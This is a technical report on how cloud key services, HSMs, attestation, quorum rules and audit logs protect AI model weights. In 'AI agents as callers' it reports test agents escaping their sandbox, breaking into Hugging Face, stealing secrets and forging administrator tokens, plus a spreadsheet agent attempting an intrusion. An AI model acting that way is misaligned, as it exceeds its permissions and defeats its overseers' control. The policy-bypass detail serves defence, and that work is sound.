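A separate HSM also does little to protect weights from the cloud provider while the model is running. Suppose a developer holds its root key in its own building and runs the example model on AWS. The KMS handles the readable data key, and the decrypted weights then stay in the memory of servers that AWS owns. A dishonest AWS employee with enough access to those servers could read the weights without the root key. Hardware that encrypts memory can make this much harder, but it is part of the server, not the HSM.

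The location of the root key matters more for weights that nobody is running. If the developer retires the model, leaves its 800 GB in S3 and disconnects the external key store, AWS can't decrypt the files, even if an insider tries to or a court orders it. With an ordinary root key in the shared service, the developer has to trust AWS not to use it.

The choice between a shared key service and a dedicated module also matters when one company stores the checkpoints and another runs the model. A developer might keep backups with one cloud provider and run its servers with a second, or in its own data centre. If it encrypts the checkpoints before upload and keeps the root key away from the storage provider, that provider's employees cannot read the weights. The developer would lose this protection if it kept the root key in the storage provider's KMS.

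Within a cloud provider, different employees manage keys and servers. A dedicated HSM can protect a checkpoint from a group of dishonest KMS operators who have no access to the model servers. This threat is narrower than an attack by the provider as a whole, and most developers are less likely to face it than an intruder with stolen credentials.

An AI company that says an HSM protects its weights could be describing any of these arrangements. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know who administers the HSM, who can change its permissions, and who owns the machines that decrypt the weights.

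## What the module protects when a caller has valid credentials

Wherever a developer keeps its root key, the HSM has to unwrap data keys on request so that servers can load the model. A KMS adds a permission check to what cryptographers call a decryption oracle, a system that decrypts what callers send it without revealing its key. A thief whose credentials pass the check can have the HSM unwrap data keys just as a model server can, and each unwrapped key decrypts every file encrypted under it.

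### Stealing the root key and using it

A thief with a copy of the root key could unwrap data keys on their own computer for years, and the KMS would have no record of it. Deleting the key from the HSM wouldn't affect the copy. HSMs resist this kind of theft well because they export keys only in encrypted form and erase them when they detect tampering.

Permission to use the root key gives a thief less than a copy of the key would. The thief has to send each wrapped key to the KMS, which stops unwrapping keys for them once the developer withdraws the permission. Any checkpoint the developer later encrypts under new data keys is safe from the thief. But they can probably still decrypt the checkpoint they were after, because unwrapping the example model's 160 file keys takes about a sixtieth of a second at AWS's default limit of 10,000 calls a second, while withdrawing a permission can take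 several seconds. Downloading the 800 GB takes about 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, but a thief who already has the encrypted files can skip that step.

AWS's KMS has a public interface, as Trail of Bits notes, so a thief can use stolen credentials from anywhere unless a policy restricts the network. The encryption context doesn't stop the thief, because its labels aren't secret and may contain only the file's name.

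### Which attackers can read the weights

To read an encrypted checkpoint, an attacker needs the files and a way to get them decrypted. The table assumes the developer encrypts the checkpoint under a root key in a cloud KMS.

| Attacker | Do the weights stay secret? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Thief with a stolen drive of encrypted files | Yes | Permission to unwrap, which the thief lacks |
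| Someone who copies the storage bucket | Yes, if they copy ciphertext. No, if the storage service decrypts the files for them | With S3, permission to unwrap. With Google Cloud, permission to read the bucket |
| Storage administrator | With S3, yes, unless they may also unwrap. With Google Cloud, no. With client-side encryption, yes on either service, unless they may also unwrap | As for a copied bucket |
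| Thief with credentials that can't unwrap | Yes, unless the credentials can read a Google bucket or lead to wider permissions | Permission to read the bucket or to change roles and policies |
| Thief with credentials that can unwrap | No, if the thief can also get the files | Permission to unwrap |
| Intruder who controls a machine that loads the model | No | The machine's own permission to unwrap. The weights are also in its memory |
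| Administrator who can edit the key policy | No, if the administrator can also get the files | Permission to change the policy |
| Insider at the cloud provider | Yes, from staff who handle only disks. Not necessarily from staff who can reach the KMS's front-end machines or the model servers | The provider's internal controls, which the customer doesn't set |
| Thief who takes the HSM | Yes | No permission. The HSM loses its keys without power |

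A stolen drive stays unreadable only while the thief lacks the right credentials. The drive usually also contains the wrapped data keys, so a thief who obtains those credentials two years later can unwrap the keys unless the developer has disabled or deleted the old root key.

The rows on storage differ between providers because AWS checks whether the reader has permission to decrypt, while Google checks only whether its storage service's account, called a service agent, does. According to Google Cloud, reading fails if the agent loses this permission, so revoking it blocks every reader at once. To block a single employee, the developer has to change the permissions on the bucket. Google also encrypts file names and most other metadata under its own keys, so a storage administrator can still list and delete checkpoints after the customer has destroyed the root key.

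A thief may be able to use credentials that can't unwrap data keys to get others that can. *How an Exposed AWS Access Key Can Lead to Full Account Takeover* (Rudgers, 2026) describes attackers who found AWS access keys in a public S3 bucket and took full administrative control of the account in under ten minutes. With that much control, an attacker can usually grant themselves permission to unwrap data keys. Whether a stolen password endangers the weights therefore depends on what else the account can change, as well as its permissions on the root key.

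AWS's console lets a customer name administrators, who manage a root key, and users, who encrypt and decrypt with it. An administrator who isn't also a user can't unwrap data keys at first. But AWS's *Default key policy* warns that administrators can change the policy and create grants, so they can give themselves or anyone else that permission. People who can edit a key's tags or aliases may also be able to control access to it. Separating the two roles prevents mistakes and makes a dishonest administrator take an extra step, but it doesn't stop that administrator from decrypting the weights.

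### How permission spreads by accident

On AWS, nobody can use a root key, not even its creator, unless a policy or a grant allows it. AWS lists three sources of that permission: the key policy, which is attached to the key; policies in IAM, AWS's general permissions system, which are attached to people and roles; and grants. A developer who reads only the key policy may therefore miss most of the callers who can unwrap a checkpoint's data keys.

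AWS's default key policy can easily give callers access that nobody intended. If a customer creates a key through the AWS API without supplying a policy, AWS adds one with a single statement, which lets the account use IAM to allow any operation on the key. That statement doesn't by itself permit any employee or server to decrypt. But any IAM policy in the account that allows decryption with all keys, even one written years earlier for a billing system, will also cover the flagship model's root key.

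Powerpipe's *KMS key decryption should be restricted in IAM customer managed policy* describes an automated check that fails if a policy allows decryption with every key. The check covers policies that customers write as separate documents, but skips those written directly into a single user or role and those that AWS supplies. An account can therefore pass the check and still contain a role that can decrypt with every key.

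Trail of Bits published an example of a key policy that looks strict but isn't. It has two statements:

- The first allows every operation on the key to a principal (an identity that can make requests) whose name ends in "root".
- The second allows one role to decrypt and to generate data keys, but only from an enclave that proves it is running approved code.

In the first statement, "root" stands for the whole account, though it is easy to misread as only the root user, the account's all-powerful owner login. A request succeeds if either statement allows it, so an ordinary server with a broad IAM permission can unwrap data keys under the first statement without proving anything about its code. AWS puts the same statement in its default policy, so a developer who starts with that policy and adds a strict rule for the model servers will end up with this flaw. Trail of Bits recommends naming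 a specific user or role in the first statement, or adding a rule that explicitly denies everyone except the root user.

AWS has a good reason to include the account in its default key policy. If a policy lets only one user manage a key, and the company deletes that user when the employee leaves, nobody can manage the key without help from AWS support. Including the account prevents this because the root user exists as long as the account does. The developer has to weigh the risk of too many people reaching the key against the risk of losing control of it. For a flagship model's root key, the narrower policy seems worth the extra care.

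A broader mistake is to set the key policy's principal to an asterisk. AWS's *Examining the key policy* warns that, without further conditions, this gives every identity in every AWS account permission to use the key. A stranger could then use it after granting themselves a matching permission in their own account. To decrypt the checkpoint, they would also need the wrapped data keys and the encrypted files, so the checkpoint's security would depend entirely on its storage.

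Services that act on a user's behalf add to the list of callers. For most types of key, the AWS console adds a key policy statement that lets key users authorise other AWS services to use the key for them, so an engineer who can't edit the policy can still give a storage or database service access. According to AWS, Bedrock's main grant for an imported model includes permission to create further grants. Bedrock uses these to import models and run them on demand, and each one ends when its task does. They carry only some of the main grant's permissions, but the customer doesn't approve them individually.

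On Google Cloud, an optional feature called Autokey creates keys when developers create storage and gives the service agents permission to use them. Google Cloud recommends Autokey if the keys meet the customer's needs, and it prevents some mistakes in setting up keys by hand. But no key administrator has to review each new key, so the bucket's permissions alone determine who can read a checkpoint.

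Another organisation can also end up controlling the key that protects a developer's checkpoint. A training job may refer to a root key by an alias, a short name such as "checkpoint-key", when it uploads files to a bucket in another account. AWS warns that the KMS then looks up the alias in the uploader's account, so the files may be encrypted under the uploader's key. If a contractor runs the job, the contractor's administrators then control that key. Giving the key's full identifier avoids the problem.

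A last source of accidental access is a credential that many jobs share. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 security incident says that many of its research jobs used the same credential for Artifactory, a server that distributes software packages. AI agents on those jobs used it to leave messages for one another, which OpenAI hadn't intended. In June, some of the agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the credential into an administrator's. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs in early July. A shared role that can unwrap data keys creates the same exposure, because the least protected job with that role can decrypt every checkpoint the others can.

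### Break-ins that encryption didn't stop

In December 2022, an intruder stole encrypted data from CircleCI, a company that builds and tests its customers' code, without breaking the encryption. According to CircleCI (2023), malware on an engineer's laptop stole a session that the engineer had already opened with two-factor authentication. The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the intruder could create them too. The intruder copied customers' passwords, tokens and keys from several databases. All the data was encrypted on disk, but the intruder also took encryption keys from the memory of a running program.

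This case matches the table's row for an intruder on a machine that loads the model. CircleCI doesn't say whether an HSM protected its keys, but one would have made little difference, because the program needed readable keys to work. The company shut down the engineer's access on 4 January 2023, 13 days after the theft. By then, changing the encryption keys couldn't make the stolen data secret again, so customers had to replace the stolen passwords and tokens. The developer of a stolen model can't do the same with the weights in the thief's copy.

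In Capital One's 2019 breach, a misconfigured firewall let an attacker trick a server into making requests for them, and the server's role had too many permissions, according to a catalogue of AWS customer incidents on Ecosyste.ms. The attacker obtained 100 million credit applications. If a model server's role could read the bucket and unwrap the keys, an attacker could use the same method to fetch the checkpoint without stealing a password or breaking into the operating system.

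The attack on Resolv Labs, a cryptocurrency company, shows how an intruder can profit from a key in a KMS, although the key was used for signing rather than encryption. Resolv issued a token meant to be worth one dollar and used a key in AWS's KMS to authorise the creation of new ones. Rekt's *Resolv Labs* traces the breach to a stolen GitHub login. The attacker used it to run a malicious automated job that collected further credentials, then spent days exploring Resolv's cloud systems. According to CertiK, a blockchain security company, the attacker created 50 million tokens on 22 March 2026 and another 30 million about two hours later. Rekt puts the attacker's deposits at $300,000.

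CertiK says that the attacker "gained access to a private key" through a compromise of Resolv's KMS. That could mean the key left the KMS or the attacker had the KMS sign with it. Signing through the KMS is more likely, because AWS's KMS is designed not to release such keys, and it would have been enough, since the attack needed only two approvals. Resolv's system did not limit how many tokens one approval could create, just as a KMS does not limit how many gigabytes one data key can decrypt.

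### AI agents as callers

A KMS checks a caller's credentials but cannot distinguish between a person, an ordinary program and an AI agent using them. AI companies increasingly run agents on the same research systems that store their models, so an agent that finds credentials, or already has them for its work, could also call the KMS.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in these tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. On 19 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reports that they took tokens from a compromised machine, then used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where the company stores passwords and keys. These included keys for Artifactory and credentials for a security monitoring tool.

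OpenAI doesn't report that the agents obtained keys to any model's weights. It later moved the affected models' checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them. It describes these steps as part of containing the models, not as a response to stolen weight keys. The incident is still relevant to checkpoints because the secrets service, like a KMS, gave protected data to callers with valid credentials, and those callers were software that nobody had authorised to request the data.

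Another part of the incident shows what an HSM might have prevented. On 13 July, agents broke into Artifactory, copied its key for signing login tokens, and used it to forge an administrator's token. On 19 July, agents running a different model found the stolen key in files the earlier agents had left behind and forged another administrator's token. If the signing key had been in an HSM, the first group could still have requested signatures while they controlled the server, but they couldn't have left a copy of the key for others to use six days later.

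OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. The agents read the secrets about two hours and 40 minutes later, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. An intruder with permission to unwrap the keys for the example's 800 GB checkpoint could copy it in much less time than that.

Agents can behave this way outside hacking tests too, so a developer can't protect its checkpoints just by keeping them away from those tests. In May, according to OpenAI, an agent assigned to complete a spreadsheet tried to break into Artifactory because it couldn't reach files that the task mentioned. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the behaviour of AI agents, said that cheating outside cybersecurity tests is more concerning than cheating within them, according to a news agency report that Insurance Journal published as *OpenAI Report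 Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). A developer should therefore assume that an agent doing routine work might use any credentials within its reach, including a training job's permission to unwrap old checkpoints.

### Official advice to store weights in an HSM

Some government guidance suggests storing the weights themselves in an HSM. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from five countries, advises organisations to isolate weight storage when they run other companies' models. Its examples are a protected storage vault, a highly restricted part of the network, and "using an HSM".

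The last suggestion, taken literally, doesn't suit a large model. The example's 800 GB of weights are 25 billion times the size of a 32-byte key. The cloud HSMs described earlier are built for keys and other short secrets, and AWS doesn't keep its customers' root keys in its HSMs permanently. A very small model might fit in some device, but a device with room for 800 GB would still have to send the weights to GPU servers whenever someone ran the model. An intruder on those servers could copy them as before.

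The guidance makes more sense if "using an HSM" means what NSA recommends elsewhere in the same document, which is to encrypt weights in storage and put the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". For archived models, NSA also recommends keeping the keys and the encrypted files in different places, so that nobody can get both from one location. This is sound advice against stolen drives and copied backups, but a thief with valid credentials can use the on-demand decryption too.

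The agencies address that thief more directly when they also advise limiting access to the weights to a small group of privileged users and requiring two people to act together. One employee's stolen login would then not be enough to decrypt a checkpoint, although the two-person rule is hard to apply to servers that load the model automatically.

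## Limiting key use to approved machines and people

For servers that load models automatically, a developer can have the KMS check both the server's credentials and the software it is running before providing a data key. The software check relies on attestation, in which a machine's hardware signs a statement of what software the machine is running. A thief who copies a model server's credentials to a laptop can't use them to unwrap data keys, because the laptop can't produce the required statement.

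### Attested key release with AWS Nitro Enclaves

A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that uses processor cores and memory set aside from an ordinary AWS server, its parent. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones, gives the parent no access to them. Suppose an enclave has to decrypt one shard of a checkpoint:

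1. When the developer builds the enclave's software image, the build tool prints hashes of its contents, called measurements. The developer copies them into the root key's policy.
2. The running enclave creates a new key pair and asks the hypervisor for an attestation document. The hypervisor puts the enclave's measurements, the time and the new public key in the document and signs it.
3. The enclave sends the document and the shard's wrapped data key to the KMS, using ordinary AWS credentials.
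4. The KMS checks the signature and the time, and compares the measurements with those in the policy.
5. If they match, the KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the enclave's public key.
6. The enclave decrypts the data key with its private key, which has never left its memory.

The parent relays the reply but can't read the data key. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* says that a request without a valid attestation document fails this condition. The developer still has to make sure that no other statement in the policy grants the caller access.

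AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six measurements, each of which a policy can require:

| Measurement | What it identifies | What requiring it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The whole image | Any change to the image |
| PCR1 | The operating system kernel and startup files | A different kernel |
| PCR2 | The application | A different application |
| PCR3 | The parent server's role | The approved image on a server with another role |
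| PCR4 | The parent server's ID | The approved image on any other server |
| PCR8 | The certificate used to sign the image | Images that someone else signed |

If an engineer starts an enclave in debug mode or attaches a console, the measurements are all zeros, so the engineer can't get the production key while debugging.

A policy that requires the exact image must be edited after every software update, so somebody must always have permission to edit it. Requiring the signing certificate instead avoids these edits, but anyone who steals the signing key can then approve their own software. Trail of Bits generally favours the exact image, while AWS recommends combining the certificate with the parent's role for flexibility. Requiring the parent's ID is impractical for a large service, because a developer who launched 1,000 replicas would then have to add 1,000 IDs to the policy.

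### Attacks that attestation leaves open

In August 2026, Trail of Bits listed what an intruder who controls the parent server can still do. The KMS accepts an attestation document for up to five minutes and doesn't check that it belongs to the request it arrives with. The intruder can therefore copy a document and attach it to other requests, with different wrapped keys. The KMS encrypts its replies to the enclave, so the intruder can't read them, but can deliver them at the wrong moment and confuse the enclave's software. A nonce in the document could tie it to one request, but the KMS ignores the nonce field.

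An intruder who can alter the traffic can also forge a reply. The attestation document contains the enclave's public key, so anyone who sees the document can encrypt their own data key to the enclave. If the intruder also replaces the stored weights, the enclave loads the intruder's model. This doesn't expose the developer's weights, but users may send confidential questions to a model the developer never approved.

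Substituting the root key is more serious. An encryption context can prevent an intruder from swapping data keys under the same root key, but the intruder may be able to make the enclave use a different root key that has no attestation condition. If the enclave then saves a checkpoint, the intruder can unwrap the checkpoint's data key from any machine and read the weights.

Trail of Bits recommends several defences:

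- **Fix the root key.** The developer should write its full identifier into the enclave image, and the enclave should send it with each request and check it in the reply. Aliases are too ambiguous for this.
- **Encrypt the connection from inside the enclave.** The enclave should start the TLS connection itself and accept only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority, so that the parent can't alter the traffic.
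- **Check the credentials.** The image should also name the expected AWS role, because the parent could supply credentials for a different account.
- **Avoid AWS's C library for enclaves.** The consultancy found flaws in it that let the parent attack the enclave.

None of these defences protects against AWS insiders, because KMS probably works outside the HSM when it encrypts the data key for the enclave. An insider could in theory read the key at that point, even when every attestation check has worked.

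An administrator who can edit the key policy can just remove the condition. Trail of Bits describes a policy that forbids everyone from changing it, but then the developer can't add the hash of a new image, and AWS support can still restore the default policy. The enclave could check the policy before each request, but an administrator could change it right after the check. Trail of Bits suggests alerting users whenever the policy changes, though it knows of no public log that would let outsiders verify such changes.

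The broad statement in AWS's default key policy can also let callers bypass the condition. AWS suggests narrowing the statement to allow everything except decryption, but the account could still authorise policy edits and re-wrapping. The KMS can't require attestation for re-wrapping, so a caller with permission could re-wrap a checkpoint's data key under their own root key and unwrap it there. The policy should therefore restrict re-wrapping too.

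### Releasing keys to machines with GPUs

A Nitro Enclave protects CPU cores and memory, but a model with 400 billion parameters normally runs on GPUs. When AWS demonstrated using encrypted model weights in an enclave, it used a server without a GPU. For larger models, the protected environment has to include the GPUs.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes two ways to include GPUs in a confidential computing system. One uses the confidential mode available on some GPUs, in which the GPU isolates its memory, accepts encrypted data and produces its own attestation. The other attaches an ordinary GPU to a protected machine. The paper says this second approach gives incomplete protection, partly because the weights travel unencrypted from the processor to the GPU.

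AWS (2025) extended attestation from enclaves to whole servers, including those with GPUs and AI chips. Key release works much as it does for an enclave, but the measurements cover a complete operating system image. AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* says the customer is responsible for configuring that image, including shutting out the customer's own administrators. The measurements describe the server as it started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that a lasting change to the software alters them only after a restart, so an intruder who breaks into a running server can keep using its approved identity.

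In AWS's design, the machine receives one data key at a time and never receives the root key. Microsoft's *Secure Key Release feature with AKV and Azure Confidential Computing (ACC)* describes how Azure releases the HSM key itself to an attested machine, under a policy that the customer sets when creating the key as exportable. If that key wraps the data keys of 50 checkpoints, the machine can unwrap all 50 without contacting Azure again. A developer should therefore create a separate exportable key for each checkpoint and never make the root key exportable.

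In Microsoft's example, the policy checks which service issued the attestation, whether the machine is a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor, and whether it meets Azure's compliance rules. For machines with H100 GPUs, Microsoft says its attestation service can assess the virtual machine, while NVIDIA's attestation provides evidence about the GPU. A policy that checks only the virtual machine's attestation doesn't establish that the GPU is in confidential mode.

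Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a way to combine the evidence about the processor, the virtual machine and every attached GPU in a single report (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*). The key owner would release a key only if all of them passed. The draft assumes that nobody adds a GPU later and that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. The second assumption is hard to meet when a large model is split across GPUs, because they constantly exchange results.

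Google's equivalent is Confidential Space, which runs a container, a packaged application, on a protected machine. Google's attestation service issues a signed token that other Google services can use to decide whether to grant access. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* says the token includes the container's hash, the arguments that started it, and whether debugging is on. The token also includes the GPU's mode, but this covers only the GPU's driver, not the whole device. A policy must require the mode "ON", because "DEVTOOLS" behaves similarly but disables the security protections.

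*Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that support for H100 GPUs became generally available in June 2026. But Google Cloud lists the H100 as the only supported GPU, with a limit of one per machine. An H100 usually has 80 GB of memory, so the example's 800 GB of weights would need at least ten separately attested machines.

| Where the key goes | What the machine receives | What the provider checks | Main limitation |
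|---|---|---|---|
| AWS enclave | A data key | Image, signer and parent server | Protects processor cores and memory only |
| AWS whole server | A data key | Operating system image at startup | Doesn't detect changes while running |
| Azure confidential virtual machine | The exportable HSM key | Virtual machine and its processor | GPU needs separate evidence |
| Google Confidential Space | A token for requesting access | Container, machine and GPU driver | One H100 per machine |

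Customers can have a party other than the cloud provider judge the evidence. Lugani and Narjala announced that Intel's attestation service can verify Confidential Space independently, and Intel (2026) says the service can assess machines with several H100 or B200 GPUs. Microsoft's *Azure Key Vault secure key release policy grammar* also allows other attestation services if their tokens meet its requirements.

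Shared clusters add another difficulty because Kubernetes, which many companies use to run containers, can place several on one server. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that an attestation made when the server starts can't include containers that start later, so it can't be used to tell them apart. If the key service relies on that attestation alone, a test program could obtain the key meant for the model server beside it. The company, which sells a version of Kubernetes for confidential computing, adds proof of each container's identity.

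### The Weight Custody Manifest

A developer that sends a model to a customer's data centre has less control than one using its own cloud account, because the customer runs the machines and may want to copy the weights. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a preview of an open standard for this case, the Weight Custody Manifest, which sets out the conditions under which a key broker may release a model's key.

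In the exchange described in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the customer's machine asks the broker for a single-use challenge. The processor, and the GPU if the conditions require it, produce attestations that link the challenge to a measurement of the running software and a key for receiving the reply. The broker checks the signatures, certificates and freshness, then encrypts the decryption key to that machine. Tying the attestation to a challenge prevents its reuse, which AWS's KMS allows for five minutes. Google Cloud explains that its method for outside services also prevents reuse, by deriving a nonce from the secure connection.

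OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Azure and Google Cloud. The public demonstration is much less convincing because, Pogorelec reports, it runs the broker and the model's software in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing them shows that the software follows the protocol, but a developer would still have to test the hardware before trusting it with weights.

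Even on real hardware, the broker can't tell whether an attestation came from a genuine machine or from someone who has extracted the machine's signing key. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved the problem. The problem matters more here than in a cloud data centre because the customer has the hardware and plenty of time. The developer can refuse to release the key again, but can't retrieve weights the customer has already extracted.

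### Separating duties and requiring several approvals

Once only approved software can unwrap a key, a thief's easiest target may be the person who approves the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an intruder who takes over an administrator's AWS account, finds the encrypted weights and their root key, and uses "a simple policy edit" to gain permission to decrypt.

Separation of duties assigns key management and key use to different people. By itself, it doesn't stop administrators from giving themselves use of a key, because they can edit the key's policy. Trail of Bits still recommends it, along with a second login factor for critical actions such as deletion. AWS can also require that the administrator used that factor recently.

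One remedy is to divide control among several accounts. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave*, the documentation for a small software project, recommends splitting a master key into shares and protecting each with an attested root key in a different AWS account. Different people run the accounts, and the enclave needs a minimum number of shares to rebuild the master key. If the minimum is three out of five, an intruder would have to change a policy in each of three accounts. Each account's administrators also review every new enclave image, so updates take longer.

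Another remedy is to run the key service outside the cloud account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this removes the risk that someone who has taken over the account will edit the policy. However, the developer then has to protect the keys and verify attestations with its own software, and mistakes in either could expose the weights.

Quorum approval addresses the same risk by requiring, for example, three of five administrators to agree. It works well for changes that are rare and important:

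- editing a root key's policy or the list of approved software images;
- exporting a key, or creating one that machines can export;
- giving a person, rather than a server, permission to decrypt a checkpoint.

An administrator can spend an hour checking such a request, and a delay until the next morning usually does little harm. Model loads are more frequent and more urgent. Suppose a service's 1,000 replicas each restart twice a day. If every load needed three approvals, and each took one minute, the administrators would spend 100 hours a day on them. They would soon approve requests without looking, including a thief's. After a crash at night, the service would also stay down until enough administrators were awake to approve the loads.

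With attestation, people don't have to approve key use as often. Three administrators can review a new version of the loading software and approve its hash, and the KMS can then check thousands of loads against that hash. The developer has to require the same quorum for editing the hash, though, or one administrator can change it without the others' approval.

### Limits on time, place and number of requests

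Time limits shorten the period in which a stolen credential is useful. If an engineer needs to open an archived checkpoint for two hours a month, and permission expires after those two hours, a thief could use the credential less than 0.3% of the time. But a thief who steals it during those two hours needs only a fraction of a second to unwrap the keys.

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a stricter approach: keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights. This suits an archived model or one that only a few researchers use. A public deployment that restarts replicas all day would need the key service connected almost constantly.

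Network conditions limit where a request can come from. On AWS, a policy can accept requests only from the developer's own private network. Trail of Bits recommends this even when the policy already requires attestation, because it makes the use of stolen credentials easier to detect. The restriction stops a thief outside the network but not an intruder on a server inside it.

Caps on the number of unwrap requests are the weakest of these limits. Trail of Bits advises restricting how many KMS requests users can trigger, but mainly to control costs and prevent outages. A cap does little against theft, because a thief needs only one unwrap to decrypt a checkpoint that has one data key. If the checkpoint has 160 file keys, any cap high enough for a server to load the model also lets a thief decrypt all of it.

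A cap could still protect an archive. A month of hourly saves produces 720 checkpoints, and an evaluation job may need only one. AWS's request limits apply per second, so a developer who wanted a daily cap would have to put its own software in front of the KMS. It is usually simpler to give the job permission for one checkpoint, and a thief may want only the newest one, which a cap would not protect.

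### What approved software does with the key

Release rules don't control what a machine does with a key after receiving it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the program in the protected environment must use the decrypted weights only to run the model, and in particular must not send them out through the channel that carries the model's answers. Attestation can show that the program is the one the developer approved, but people have to read the code to find out whether it leaks the weights.

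An approved image can contain malicious code that reading the source code wouldn't reveal. An attacker who breaks into the build system can add it before the build tool calculates the hash, and the developer may then approve that hash. The paper recommends reproducible builds, in which different parties compile the same source and check that they get identical images. It also advises removing unnecessary third-party software, since a flaw in any library in the image could let an attacker reach the weights.

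The hash covers the loading program, which may serve many models, but not necessarily the files it opens later. For example, a malicious pickle file could run its own code inside the protected environment after the attestation check. Using safetensors and verifying a signature on the weights before loading them would prevent this attack.

An intruder who exploits an ordinary bug in an approved model server can read its memory or have it request more data keys, and the KMS still receives the correct measurements each time. The KMS also can't detect a loader that copies the decrypted weights to another server if the copying code was in the image the developer approved.

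## What audit logs of key use show and miss

If a thief passes every permission and attestation check, an audit log may give the developer the first sign of the theft. The KMS can record who asked to unwrap a data key, when, and from where. The record ends when the KMS returns the key, so it doesn't cover what the caller does with the weights.

### One log entry for an unwrap request

AWS records calls to its KMS in a logging service called CloudTrail. A sample entry in AWS's *Decrypt* includes these fields:

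| Field | Value in the sample | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | A user named Alice, with an account number and access key ID | Whose credentials made the request |
| Time | 20 May 2025, 20:45:00 UTC | When the request arrived, to the second |
| Network address | 192.0.2.0 | Where the request came from |
| Key | The root key's full identifier and the ID of its key material | Which root key, and which version of it, unwrapped the data key |
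| Encryption context | "Department: Engineering" and "Project: Alpha" | Which labels the caller supplied |
| Result | No error code | The KMS unwrapped the key |
| Connection | TLS 1.2, with the cipher suite | How the reply was protected on its way back |

The caller field doesn't show who was using the credentials. A thief with Alice's access key appears in the log as Alice, perhaps at an unfamiliar address. If the thief works from a model server that Alice normally uses, the address will be familiar too.

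AWS leaves both the wrapped and the readable data key out of the log entry. This keeps the key from people who read the logs, but only the encryption context can then identify a file. If a developer sets the context to "model: flagship" for all 160 shards, loading them produces 160 almost identical entries. Including the training step and file number in the context would show exactly which shards the caller could open.

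The log entry for a failed request includes an error code. In one of AWS's sample entries, the request failed because the caller named the wrong root key. Such entries can reveal someone testing stolen credentials, but AWS logs failed requests only in some cases. If AWS refuses a caller from another account, the entry appears only in the caller's log. A stranger could therefore test a developer's root key from their own account without appearing in the developer's log.

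According to AWS's *Monitoring attested requests*, the log entry for a request with an attestation document has an extra field containing information from that document. If only approved enclaves should unwrap a checkpoint's keys, an entry for a successful unwrap request without this field means that some policy statement allowed a caller to bypass that restriction.

In newer log entries, the connection field shows whether the connection used a post-quantum key exchange. A developer responding to the December warning about public-key cryptography can use this field to list the data keys sent over older connections and re-encrypt the checkpoints they protect first.

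### What each provider records by default

AWS logs unwrap requests without any setup. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a record that covers the past 90 days and that customers can't alter, though they can search only one account and region at a time. To keep entries longer, a customer has to create a trail, which copies them to a storage bucket.

Google Cloud's default logs are less useful for investigating a theft because they omit decryption. *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classifies decryption as reading data, which puts it in the Data Access logs. According to the *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, these are off by default for every service except BigQuery because they can be very large. Google always logs changes to permissions. A customer who never changed the defaults could therefore find out that an administrator had gained permission to unwrap keys,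 but not whether they had used it.

Azure customers also have to turn logging on. Microsoft says its incident response team has seen attackers target Key Vault, and that these attacks often leave little evidence if the customer hasn't configured detailed logging.

| | AWS KMS | Google Cloud KMS | Azure Key Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwraps logged by default | Yes, for 90 days | No | No |
| What the customer must set up | A trail, to keep entries longer | Data Access logs | A diagnostic setting |
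| Stated delay | About 5 minutes on average | None given in the overview | 10 minutes at most |

AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives a figure for how long log entries take to arrive, but AWS doesn't guarantee it. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) reports delays measured in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. Entries took about two and a half minutes on average, and 99% arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than one in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. In a region with little activity, nearly every entry took five minutes, so a developer who keeps archived checkpoints in a quiet region should expect slightly later alerts.

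A missing log entry doesn't prove that nobody used a key. Microsoft warns that Azure resource logs, which include Key Vault's, can lose small amounts of data.

Customers get no record of how provider-owned keys are used, as AWS says of the keys Bedrock uses by default for imported models. If the customer adds a second layer of encryption under its own root key, Bedrock's requests to use that key appear in the customer's log.

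### The difference between key use and data use

The KMS has no information about what a caller does with a data key after unwrapping it, so its logs can't show how many bytes the caller decrypts, where those bytes go, or whether the caller erases the key. Suppose two callers each unwrap the single data key for the example's 800 GB checkpoint. One loads the model and erases the key. The other saves the 32-byte key and uses it six months later on a stolen backup. Their log entries can be identical except for the caller, time and address.

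A thief can also get a readable data key without an unwrap request by keeping the copy a training server receives when it saves a checkpoint. The log shows only the training job's normal request for a new key.

If a thief re-wraps a data key under their own root key, the developer's log records the re-wrap, but the later unwrap appears only in the thief's log. The developer should therefore treat an unexpected re-wrap as seriously as an unexpected unwrap.

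### How the number of keys and caching change the record

Loading the same model can produce thousands of audit log entries or none, depending on how the developer arranged the keys. The table assumes 160 files and 1,000 identical replicas.

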